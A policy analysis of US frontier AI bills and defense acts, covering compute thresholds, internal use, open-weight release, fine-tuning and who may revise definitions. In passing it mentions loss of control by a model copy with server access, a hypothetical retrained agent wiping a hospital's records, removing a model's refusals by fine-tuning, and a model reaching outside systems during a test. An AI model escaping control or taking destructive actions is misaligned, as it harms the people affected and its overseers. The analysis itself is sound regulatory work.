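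Automated research is another reason to cover models before release. A model used to research and develop later models may never have a customer, and a company could replace it with its successor before either was ready for release. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own.

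A rule that covered only release would also give companies a reason not to release their models. A laboratory could keep a model private and earn money by using it to trade shares, design drugs or train better models, while its competitors waited for approval to sell theirs.

For misuse, though, release matters far more. If one person in a million would use a model to plan an attack, a model with 500 million users would have about

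500,000,000 × 10^-6 = 500

such users, while a laboratory with 10,000 employees would expect 0.01. Employees also work under supervision, and the company can switch the model off. These numbers are less reassuring about loss of control, because a single copy with access to the right servers could be enough. They don't help if a spy steals the weights, either. Rules on internal use and rules on release address different dangers, so one can't replace the other.

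### Burden, trade secrets and feasibility

Internal use is harder to define than release. During a 60-day training run, engineers might save a copy of the model every day and test each one. If a law required a government examination before any internal use, the company would need 60 examinations before it had a finished product, and each examination would also be a use of the model. A better rule could exempt tests in an isolated environment and require an examination before the model gets access to the company's code, other working systems or the internet. The exemption would have to apply only if the environment was actually isolated, since a configuration error connected Anthropic's supposedly simulated tests to the outside world.

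A company-size test can spare smaller companies what a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, called "unnecessary federal red tape". For a company that spends billions of dollars on research, the delay caused by a rule on internal use would be a bigger problem than the red tape. If engineers had to wait six weeks to use each new model, they would work with an older one in the meantime, while a foreign competitor might not have to wait.

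Companies also fear that their trade secrets will leak. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy request a system's code, training data and weights, but has no section on how the department must protect them. Federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but that doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the department's computers, which would become a second place to steal the weights. The FRONTIER Act calls for secure submission and allows developers to redact published documents if they justify the redactions. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could reduce the risk of theft by testing models on the companies' own machines, although they would learn a great deal about how those companies work.

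*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". It instead supports the Obernolte–Trahan approach of licensing private verifiers, who could develop methods and monitor risks continuously. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its deployment.

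ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* starts from a similar gap but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the government has to do this work first because no independent private market for it exists yet, and can hand it over gradually if a healthy market develops. Good tests are scarce under either approach. The government can at least compel access and use classified information about weapons, which makes starting with the government more plausible for the most dangerous capabilities. Private firms may find it easier to hire enough engineers.

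The number of engineers needed depends heavily on whether the law requires testing during training, before internal use or before release. Suppose developers produce 30 new or substantially changed frontier models a year, and one team takes six weeks to test a model. A team could test about eight models a year, so testing before release would take four teams. Testing each model before internal use as well would take eight teams. Testing every significant version made during training could take dozens, and the government would be recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies.

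Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act very long given the pace of AI. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the country still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Eighteen months may therefore be too long to wait given the risk, yet not long enough for the agency to do its work. One way to reduce this conflict would be to start with duties that need no new science, such as telling the government when internal use begins and what the model can access.

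### Whether the definitions would end open-weight release

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Critics object that rules on frontier models could end this practice. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a version of this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024, warning that the bill would hold original developers responsible for other people's misuse and that its shutdown requirement would discourage open development. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, whereas it could withdraw a hosted chatbot in minutes.

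S. 2938's definition of "deploy" explicitly includes open-weight release, so the developer would have to take part in the program and supply what the Secretary requests, just as it would for a hosted chatbot. The bill would not ban open-weight release, and a model's test results could not prevent it. A website that only hosted the files would probably not be deploying them, because the definition covers only actions by a developer.

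The bill also spares an original developer from fines for what others do with its model, because it bars a person from deploying a system unless "that person" complies and fines whoever violates the rule. The heavier burden would fall on people who modify models. A student who substantially modified one could count as a developer, like the hospital that adapts a downloaded model, and posting the result online would count as deploying it. Few students would risk the daily fine. The objection is therefore wrong about release by large companies but largely right about the sharing and improvement that make open weights useful. California's rule about a developer's own computing power would fix most of this problem.

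The FRONTIER Act is easier on people who modify models, provided courts read its broken reference to the compute threshold as a test of each company's own training. It also lets a large developer publish weights, but the developer would have to consider what others could do with them, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a risk to which deployment "will materially contribute". If outsiders could remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, a plan that relied on those safeguards would be inadequate. This duty to plan for modified versions is different from having to pay damages for them.

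A critical safety incident includes "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights, which could cause problems for developers who publish their weights. Some open-weight licenses prohibit certain uses or changes, so a user who broke the license by removing safety training might have made an unauthorized modification. Read literally, the clause would give the developer 72 hours to report each case it learned of, possibly thousands. Congress surely had hackers in mind, and it could exclude weights that a developer has deliberately published.

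The objection has more force against MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act. A regulator deciding whether to license an open-weight model would have to consider every later version, since suspending the license would do little once people had the files. It might reasonably refuse a model it would approve as a hosted service. The SAFE AI Act's standards could have the same effect if they required a developer to be able to shut its model down. The amended SB 1047 dealt with this by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

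Liability for modified versions depends on how the SAFE AI Act defines a developer's own model. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger retrains the model to ignore safety limits, and the retrained agent wipes a hospital's records while trying to free up storage. If the agent still counts as the company's model, the company could owe the hospital compensation for damage caused by the stranger's changes, and insurers would struggle to price the risk of publishing weights. If responsibility passes to whoever made the last substantial change, the company would not be liable, but the hospital may have no one to sue who can pay. Lawmakers could instead hold the original developer liable only when the harm was a foreseeable result of publishing the weights and the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions.

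## Who may change a definition after enactment

A definition that suits the models of 2026 may not suit those of 2030, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Congress can pass a new law each time a definition becomes outdated, or it can let an agency revise the definition. It can also limit how much, how quickly or in which direction the agency may change it.

If a law doesn't mention revision, only the legislature can change the definition. A frontier AI bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may be needed then. The finding doesn't require anyone to check whether those models have come to pose that risk.

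### Revisions that need an act of Congress

S. 5616, the Romney bill of December 2024, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress, at least every two years, any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model. The Secretary would have had to base them on the ability of AI models to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A recommendation could have proposed replacing the compute threshold with a capability test, but it would have had no legal effect until Congress passed a law.

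The bill's definition of a covered model begins "Except as provided in subparagraph (B)", but subparagraph (B) only requires the Secretary to send recommendations and creates no exception. The opening words may be left over from a draft that gave the Secretary more power.

S. 2938 goes slightly further by letting the Secretary of Energy propose, by rule, a new definition of an "advanced artificial intelligence system" to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill doesn't limit what the new definition may contain, so the Secretary could propose a lower number, a minimum company size or a list of dangerous abilities. But the definition takes effect only if Congress then enacts a joint resolution approving it.

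A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, so approving the Secretary's definition would take the same votes as passing a bill with a new definition. The Secretary would save Congress some work by supplying a finished text and, normally, a record of public comments on it. Some laws that require congressional approval also guarantee a prompt vote and limit debate. S. 2938 does neither, so a committee could ignore the proposal, and 41 senators could block it by refusing to end debate.

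The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* prevented the sponsors from making approval much easier by leaving out one chamber or the president. An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. Federal law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension, and the House did so in 1975. The Court held that this was unconstitutional because an action by Congress that changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature must pass both chambers and go to the president. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed a ruling against a legislative veto that required both chambers but left out the president.

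A new AI definition would change the duties of people outside Congress, since it could expose a company to a fine of at least $1 million a day. If S. 2938 had let the definition take effect after a vote of the Senate alone, a newly covered company would have had a strong case against the definition. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the Secretary's rule take effect without congressional approval, but it would then lose the control that the sponsors evidently wanted.

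This control delays changes to the definition. S. 2938 requires a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and an update every year, so the Secretary could tell Congress annually that 10^26 was out of date but could not change it. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Epoch AI and MIT's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start of the program would take about 7 × 10^22 at the end, about 1,400 times fewer. An estimate from past models is unreliable over seven years, but even a much slower rate would leave the definition far out of date.

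### The power to raise thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise some of the numbers in its definitions without a vote in Congress. Under section 3(f) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may "by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds for larger developers. The section gives the Under Secretary no express power to lower these thresholds, and no power to change other numbers in the definitions, such as the 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophic risk.

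At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its reasons. To raise a threshold, the Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule, which could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the comment process took a year, a company hoping to escape coverage would wait about 18 months. The change would apply only to later obligations, so it wouldn't excuse an audit the company had already missed.

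When choosing a level that covers the dangerous models and developers and no others, the official must consider progress in algorithms and hardware, the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on entities subject to sections 5 and 6, which deal with independent verification and how duties accumulate from tier to tier. The list omits section 4, which contains most of the duties of smaller frontier developers, possibly because the drafters renumbered the bill.

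These instructions don't fit a power only to raise thresholds. Inflation and cheaper chips are reasons to raise a threshold, but better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the compute threshold, because a dangerous model then needs fewer operations. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes the thresholds as "calibrated to reach" developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but raising a threshold can't bring any more developers under the law.

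The bill also leaves unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. For example, the Under Secretary might raise the compute threshold to 10^27 in 2029, and testers might find a year later that a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations is dangerous. An agency can normally repeal its own rules, and repealing this one would bring back the statutory threshold of 10^26. A developer could object that the repeal was a decrease, which the bill doesn't authorize. The Under Secretary would have the better argument, because the repeal would only restore a number Congress chose, but adding a sentence to the bill would settle the question.

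| Text | Who may act | What the official or agency may do | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Secretary of Commerce | Recommend changes at least every two years | The old definition remains |
| S. 2938 | Secretary of Energy | Propose any new definition | The old definition remains |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds | The higher threshold takes effect |
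| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Federal Trade Commission | Add services comparable to those on its list | The wider list takes effect |

Congress could still cancel an increase under the FRONTIER Act. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a federal rule by joint resolution, with a faster procedure in the Senate. Overturning a rule this way takes as many steps as approving one under S. 2938, but the agency's increase stands if Congress does nothing.

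### How capable models could fall below the threshold

Suppose the July text became law on January 1, 2027, and testers showed on the same day that a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The model would be above the threshold, so its developer would have duties under the law. If the compute needed for that ability halves every h months, the amount needed after t months is

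2 × 10^26 × 2^(−t/h).

The table shows this amount for the central estimate of eight months and for the two ends of the range, five and 14 months.

| Date | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| January 2028 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| January 2029 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^25 |
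| January 2031 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

At the central rate, a developer could match the dangerous model from September 2027 without exceeding the threshold of 10^26 operations. By January 2029, the deadline for the first review, it would need a quarter of that number. That would cost about $35 million, even at the chip rental price of $2 an hour used earlier. By 2031 the cost would be about $4 million. Progress may be slower for small models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, which would delay these dates. But at all three rates, the number of operations needed to match the model falls below the threshold before the first review is due.

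The Under Secretary could then publish a finding that an increase wasn't warranted and ask Congress for a new law, but couldn't lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25. The new model wouldn't be a frontier model, so the bill's emergency orders wouldn't apply to it. Even a very large developer could leave it out of its risk plan, which has to cover only frontier models.

The original model would remain covered, and the law might still apply to the first developer to gain each dangerous ability. That matters a good deal if that developer finds the danger early enough for others to prepare, but less once many companies can reproduce the ability cheaply, especially if one of them publishes the weights.

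### Cheaper computing and ordinary firms

The argument for raising thresholds starts from the cost of training. In a post carried by 24/7 Wall St., David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25, warning that it would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley. His claim that a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time also applies in part to 10^26.

If the price of an operation halves every two and a half years, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $140 million now would cost $35 million in five years and less than $9 million in ten. A hospital chain or an insurance company could then train its own general-purpose model above the threshold. It would become a frontier developer under the July text, with the lowest tier's reporting duties, although its model might be far behind the leading ones. If hundreds of such companies filed reports, the regulator would have less time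 for the few that mattered.

The revenue and spending thresholds would protect most of these companies from the heavier duties, and inflation would weaken that protection only slowly. At 3% inflation, the spending threshold would lose about a quarter of its real value over ten years, while the price of the training run would fall by more than nine-tenths. The power to raise thresholds is therefore most useful for the compute threshold and the lowest tier. A company in that tier would stay there even if its only frontier model became commonplace, unless the official raised the threshold.

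An increase-only rule also gives companies some certainty. A startup with a model at 5 × 10^25 operations knows that only a vote of Congress could bring that model under the law. Sponsors have a reason to offer this certainty if they want support from members wary of regulation, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

Both arguments can be right, since a fixed threshold can come to cover unremarkable models while missing dangerous ones. An official who can only raise the threshold can reduce the burden on ordinary firms but can't extend coverage to dangerous models below it.

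A power to raise or lower the threshold could also have limits. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower it to no less than 10^25, and only after publishing test results that showed a catastrophic risk from models below the current threshold. The 180-day wait would still give startups time to prepare. Congress could instead let the Under Secretary designate a particular model after testing, without changing the general threshold. The tests would have to be good enough to defend in court, and someone would need the authority to test models that the law didn't yet cover.

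An official opposed to regulation could misuse the power to raise the threshold by proposing a number so high that hardly any model exceeded it. Such a rule could be challenged under the bill's criteria, but the companies it exempted would have no reason to sue. Advocacy groups would have to show that the change injured them, which is difficult when the injury is a possible future disaster.

### Vague terms after Loper Bright

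An agency can also change what a law covers by interpreting its words. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even when its wording is unclear, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

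The Court distinguished this from cases where a statute gives an agency discretion, such as the authority to define a particular term. A court then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 3 × 10^26 under section 3(f), a judge could ask whether the official had followed the criteria and explained the choice, but wouldn't replace the number merely because another seemed better.

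The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no similar power over "loss of control", which the bill leaves undefined. The Under Secretary could publish guidance that the phrase covers a model entering outside systems during a test, but a developer facing a fine could ask a court to read it more narrowly, and the court would use its own judgment. Before *Loper Bright*, a court would have been more likely to accept any reasonable reading the agency had adopted by rule.

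"Substantial modification" falls between these two cases. The Under Secretary must issue criteria for it within 180 days of enactment and could decide, for example, which new features are significant enough to require a transparency report. But the bill defines the term as a change in how a developer deploys a model, so a criterion that covered retraining a chatbot in chemistry without changing how customers reach it might exceed the power Congress gave the Under Secretary.

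### Revision in the late-2026 bills

Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's announcement that the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt as the technology changes". This could mean that an official may revise which models the bill covers, or only that the government may update the safety standards for models already covered. The announcement describes no procedure for revising coverage. It calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, so a state could regulate a model that no longer met the federal definition.

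Hashim and colleagues described a power to make companies set limits on the growth of their models' capabilities. This power would apply only to companies the definition covers, so the regulator could use it to respond to faster progress at a frontier laboratory, but not to a small developer that reached the same capabilities while falling outside the definition.

Revising the definition matters more under the MONITOR Act's licensing rule, because a change would decide whether a company needed permission to release a model. If the bill left "advanced AI models" without a numerical threshold, the regulator couldn't count on courts to accept its interpretation after *Loper Bright*, so an express power to set and update one would be safer. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act could also remove the increase-only rule by replacing "increase" with "adjust" and requiring each review to consider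 a decrease.

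## The definitions applied to six example systems

The table below applies four bills to six example systems, as if all four were in force. It uses the 2024 Senate text of S. 3312, the text of S. 2938, the July House text of the FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act draft. Neither the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office nor the description by Hashim and colleagues gives a compute threshold for the SAFE AI Act, so that column assumes the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, applied to foundation models.

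All the results are readings of the text, which no court has interpreted.

| System | S. 3312 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (assumed threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small model that ranks job applicants | High-impact only if it replaces human discretion and its use violates rights or endangers safety | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2. Public chatbot trained with 5 × 10^26 operations; developer has $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over 36 months | No label, unless someone uses it for a listed purpose | Covered | Covered; very large frontier developer | Covered |
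| 3. Distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations that matches last year's leading models | No label, unless someone uses it for a listed purpose | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 4. Specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations | No label | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5. Model above 10^26 operations, used only inside its developer | No label, unless the developer uses it for a listed purpose | Covered if it is for use in interstate or foreign commerce | Covered; duties depend on the developer's size | Covered before internal use |
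| 6. Startup's fine-tuned version of a foreign open-weight model above 10^26 operations | No label, unless someone uses it for a listed purpose | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### The hiring tool and the chatbot under S. 3312

Employment is on S. 3312's high-impact list, but the bill may still not cover the hiring tool. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, and a recruiter reads every application with the model's ranking beside it. The model informs the recruiter's judgment without replacing it, so it isn't high-impact. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, nobody considers the other 480, and the model has arguably made the decision to reject them. The same tool could therefore be high-impact at one company and not at another, depending on how recruiters use it.

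Of the six systems, the chatbot is the most heavily regulated under the FRONTIER Act, because its developer has four times the revenue and three times the spending that the top tier requires. Under S. 3312, the chatbot has no label when its developer releases it, but a customer's use could give it one. If an electric company's engineers ask the chatbot which circuits to disconnect during a storm, it is arguably facilitating a decision about critical infrastructure. The company would then be the deployer and would owe a risk management assessment at least 30 days before it started using the chatbot this way. A manager who didn't know the engineers were consulting the chatbot could easily miss that deadline.

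### A small model made from a large one

The distilled model used about one thirty-third of the 10^26 operations in the bills' threshold. Counting the work of the larger model that taught it would make little difference. Suppose the larger model uses 200 billion parameters per token and wrote a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, the writing took

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 operations,

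which raises the total to only 3.4 × 10^24. The distilled model would pass the threshold only if the law also counted the computation that trained the larger model.

A developer can also make a small model by pruning, which means deleting the less useful parts of a large model and training the rest to recover the lost skills. The FRONTIER Act may give the opposite result for a pruned model, because its compute total includes the original training run when a developer fine-tunes "a preceding foundation model". A pruned version of the chatbot in the table could still be a frontier model, even if it were small enough to run on a phone and much weaker than the distilled model. Its developer could argue that deleting most of a model creates a new one, and the bill has no rule for when that happens.

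The SAFE AI Act could apply to the distilled model indirectly, because CAISI could make companies limit the inputs to developing frontier models. If a frontier laboratory used 10,000 copies of the distilled model to write and debug code for its next training run, that work would arguably be an input. A company that wasn't developing a frontier model could use the same copies without limit.

### The biology model

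The biology model probably fails two of the FRONTIER Act's conditions. Its training compute is a hundredth of the threshold, and it probably isn't a foundation model, because its developer trained it on biological data and designed it for a narrow kind of output. Lowering the threshold to 10^23, the figure for biological models in Biden's executive order, would therefore probably not bring it under the bill. Lowering the threshold in S. 2938 to the same figure would bring it under that bill, which doesn't require a system to be general.

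A public biology model could also reduce frontier developers' duties. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for information available from "a source other than a foundation model" would apply to a specialized biology model's output as well as to textbooks. If anyone could use the biology model to design a dangerous protein, the chatbot's developer could argue that similar designs from the chatbot posed no catastrophic risk under the Act. A regulator could answer that the chatbot also gives a novice practical help that the biology model doesn't. Congress could avoid the dispute by changing "foundation model" to "artificial intelligence model", a term the bill already defines.

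The chatbot might also operate the biology model as a tool. If the chatbot materially contributed to any resulting harm, the exclusion for combined software wouldn't apply. The chatbot's developer would therefore have to plan for what the two models could do together, but the biology model's developer would have no duties.

### The model that stays inside its developer

Whether S. 2938 covers the internal model depends on the meaning of "interstate or foreign commerce", which the bill borrows from federal firearms law. That definition excludes commerce between two places in the same state, even if it passes through another state. A laboratory with all its staff and servers in California could therefore argue that the bill does not cover its internal model, even if its network traffic went through Nevada. The argument would help few of the largest developers, which typically use data centers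 in several states.

The FRONTIER Act's foundation model definition includes models "used" in commerce as well as those made available to others, which makes it easier to apply to internal models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on LessWrong, also reads the bill's emergency orders as covering internal use. A developer in the large tier "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department, which would publish a list of the companies that filed. A laboratory that had never announced a model would therefore have to reveal that it was working at the frontier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes this registry and notes that the department would also learn who owns each company.

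Some companies might prefer to pay the penalty for not registering, which is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1% of the average annual AI development spending of a company at the bottom of the large tier. The government could also seek the bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day, which covers violations of the same section. The company would argue that the registration penalty replaces the general one, because courts often hold that a specific provision overrides a general one.

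### The startup's fine-tuned model under S. 2938

Suppose a foreign company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. An American startup with 12 employees fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of insurance documents and sells access to the result in several states. If the model uses 500 billion parameters per token, the fine-tuning takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20 operations,

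about one part in 670,000 of the original run. At the chip rental price used earlier, it would cost about $420.

The foreign model is an advanced AI system under S. 2938 because the definition depends only on computation, not the developer's location. The startup is a covered developer if it "substantially modifies" such a system. The bill doesn't define "substantially", so whether the startup is covered depends on what a court decides to measure. The table compares the insurance startup with a startup that uses a few hundred examples to remove the model's refusals.

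| Possible measure | Insurance startup | Startup that removes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation | Tiny | Even smaller |
| Share of parameters changed | Often under 1%, with common methods | Often under 1%, with common methods |
| Change in dangerous behavior | Probably small | Large |
| Change in purpose | From general use to insurance | None |

Measuring the change in dangerous behavior fits the bill's purpose best, since the testing program would estimate how likely each system is to cause harm. But a startup can't know how much its changes affect dangerous behavior without testing, and it needs to know whether the bill covers it before it sells anything.

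The European Union uses a measure that is easier to apply. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, that threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, more than 200,000 times what the insurance startup used. The drawback is that the startup that removed the refusals would also be exempt.

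Other words in the definition could cover the insurance startup even if its changes weren't substantial. The startup arguably "produces" the insurance model. It may also "code" an AI system by writing the software around the model, because the bill defines a system to include a program. A court would probably reject these arguments, since "substantially modifies" would have almost no effect if everyone who fine-tuned a model also produced one.

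The end of the definition is a bigger problem for the startup because it covers developing a system "including by taking steps to initiate a training run", and fine-tuning is a kind of training. The startup could argue that this phrase only gives an example of the activities already listed, so a fine-tuning run would count only if it amounted to a substantial modification. Both readings are plausible. Biometric Update described the program as mandatory for any developer whose systems cross the compute threshold, but that description doesn't settle whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model is a developer.

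The bill also treats companies that modify the model more harshly than those that don't. A competitor could sell access to the original foreign model without becoming a developer, unless having a copy counts as owning the system. The ban on deployment wouldn't apply to the competitor, because only a developer can "deploy" a system under the bill. However, a startup that retrained the same model to refuse dangerous requests could face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The foreign company could be a covered developer too, but the United States would have difficulty collecting a fine from it or obtaining its training data.

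### The counting rule in the FRONTIER Act

The startup's version of the model is probably a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act. The bill counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, so the total is

2 × 10^26 + 3 × 10^20 = 2.000003 × 10^26 operations.

The rule refers to fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", without saying who "the developer" is. If those words limit only which later changes count, the total includes the foreign company's run. If the rule was written on the assumption that the same developer did all the training, the startup's total is only 3 × 10^20. The word "preceding" doesn't settle the question, because companies build on their own earlier models as well as on other companies'.

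Even if the fine-tuned version is a frontier model, the startup may not be a frontier developer. Under the most natural reading of the bill's computing-power condition (the one with the broken reference to "subsection (l)"), a developer must have used more than 10^26 operations itself, which would exempt the startup.

But the reference is almost certainly to the definition of a frontier model, which contains both the number and the counting rule. If both apply, the foreign company's run counts toward the startup's computing power, and the startup becomes a frontier developer by spending $420.

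The startup has two good arguments against that result. First, if the original run always counted, anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet the computing-power condition, so the condition would have no purpose. Second, the sponsors presented the bill as narrow. In the release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, called it "a targeted bill", and Franklin's remark about a handful of companies also suggests a narrow scope.

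The definition in California's SB 53 requires a model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, which clearly ties the computation to the person. The FRONTIER Act follows much of that definition but leaves those words out, and a regulator could argue that the omission was deliberate. The startup still has the better case, but it would need a lawyer to make it. Restoring California's wording would solve the problem.

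The consequences for the startup would be less severe than under S. 2938, because it would have only the lowest tier's reporting duties. If it failed to publish a transparency report, a court could impose a small penalty, because the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day is a maximum.

The same uncertainty could matter much more under the SAFE AI Act. If the draft counts the original run and has no rule about a developer's own computing power, the startup might need a government test before its 12 employees could use the model.

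### Results the sponsors probably did not intend

The table gives one system that each bill seems to cover by accident and one that it seems to miss by accident. These are inferences from the bills' text and their sponsors' stated aims.

| Bill | Probably covered by accident | Probably missed by accident |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | The chatbot, when control-room engineers consult it informally | The hiring tool, when a recruiter makes the final choice |
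| S. 2938 | The startup's insurance model | The distilled model |
| FRONTIER Act | A weak phone model pruned from a frontier model | The biology model |
| SAFE AI Act (assumed threshold) | The startup's insurance model | The distilled model, at a company that develops no frontier models |

The argument that the hiring tool was excluded by accident is weak. The Senate committee left "facilitate" out of the high-impact definition, possibly to exclude tools that only advise a recruiter. But it kept employment on the list, and a rule that excludes most tools that advise recruiters would accomplish little in that area.

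S. 2938's exclusion of the distilled model is a clearer mistake. The bill's opening section justifies testing by citing AI's advance toward human-level ability "in virtually all domains". A model that matches last year's leading models is part of that advance, even if it took little computation to train.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to cover models that present catastrophic risk, which includes help with biological weapons, but it defines that risk only as harm involving a frontier model. The biology model is below the threshold, so it can't present a "catastrophic risk" under the bill, even if it helps someone make a biological weapon. Its exclusion seems to conflict with the bill's goal, but an official reviewing the thresholds could correctly conclude that they miss no model that presents catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

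## Why none of these definitions has become law

Since 2023, Congress has enacted a few definitions that single out certain AI systems, but only in its annual defense and intelligence acts. These definitions identify the systems that government departments are to test, study or avoid. Unlike the frontier bills, they do not impose duties on a company simply for developing an advanced model.

### What the defense acts define

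The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy for each fiscal year and often includes the year's intelligence authorization. *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), calls the act one of the few "must-pass" bills, which makes it attractive to members of Congress whose own AI bills are stuck. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025, had nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

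The act for fiscal 2024 required the Defense Department to develop a program that pays outsiders for finding faults in "foundational" AI models. It defined these as generative models trained on broad, unlabeled data and adaptable to different tasks with little fine-tuning, which is close to the definition of "foundation model" in the later frontier bills. But the department was responsible for running the program, so a company whose model met the definition had no new duty. The 2025 act, as Lawfare noted, gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a basis in statute.

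The 2026 act contains a true coverage definition, although it covers only the Defense Department's own systems. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the department must assess every "major artificial intelligence system" it has by January 2028. A system is major if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is integrated with, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
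- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions.

Under this definition, a scheduling assistant used by 600 clerks and connected to the payroll network would be a major system if a breach of that network would do serious harm. An AI agent that 40 planners use to draft war plans would have too few users to qualify, however dangerous its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. The definition also leaves out systems still in research or testing.

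Section 1535 of the same act refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a committee of senior defense officials must plan for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The section doesn't define AGI, though it does define "innovation ecosystem", a phrase that matters only for choosing some of the committee's members. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) takes its definition of AGI from IBM.

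In *S. 2604* (2025), an earlier bill for a similar committee, Senator Mike Rounds defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The enacted text omits this definition without explanation, but the omission does little harm because the committee only has to write policies and report by January 31, 2027. Its members can study a system even if they disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

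The definition in Representative LaHood's bill on protecting AI from theft also did not become law. The bill, which Congress Docket lists as H.R. 3919, defined covered systems by their dangerous capabilities. Section 6601 of the 2026 act, in the text at AGORA, gives the National Security Agency a similar task but refers only to "advanced artificial intelligence technologies". The general definitions for the intelligence part of the act, in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), cover only two terms, neither related to AI.

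| Enacted text | Term | Definition | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | Foundational AI model | Generative, broadly trained and adaptable | Defense Department |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Major AI system | Importance, number of users and use | Defense Department |
| 2026 act, section 1535 | Artificial general intelligence | None | Committee of defense officials |
| 2026 act, section 6601 | Advanced AI technologies | None | National Security Agency |
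| 2026 act, section 6604 | DeepSeek | Names the developer | Intelligence agencies |

Section 6604 bans DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. Naming a company avoids any dispute over wording, but Congress can name only companies it already knows about.

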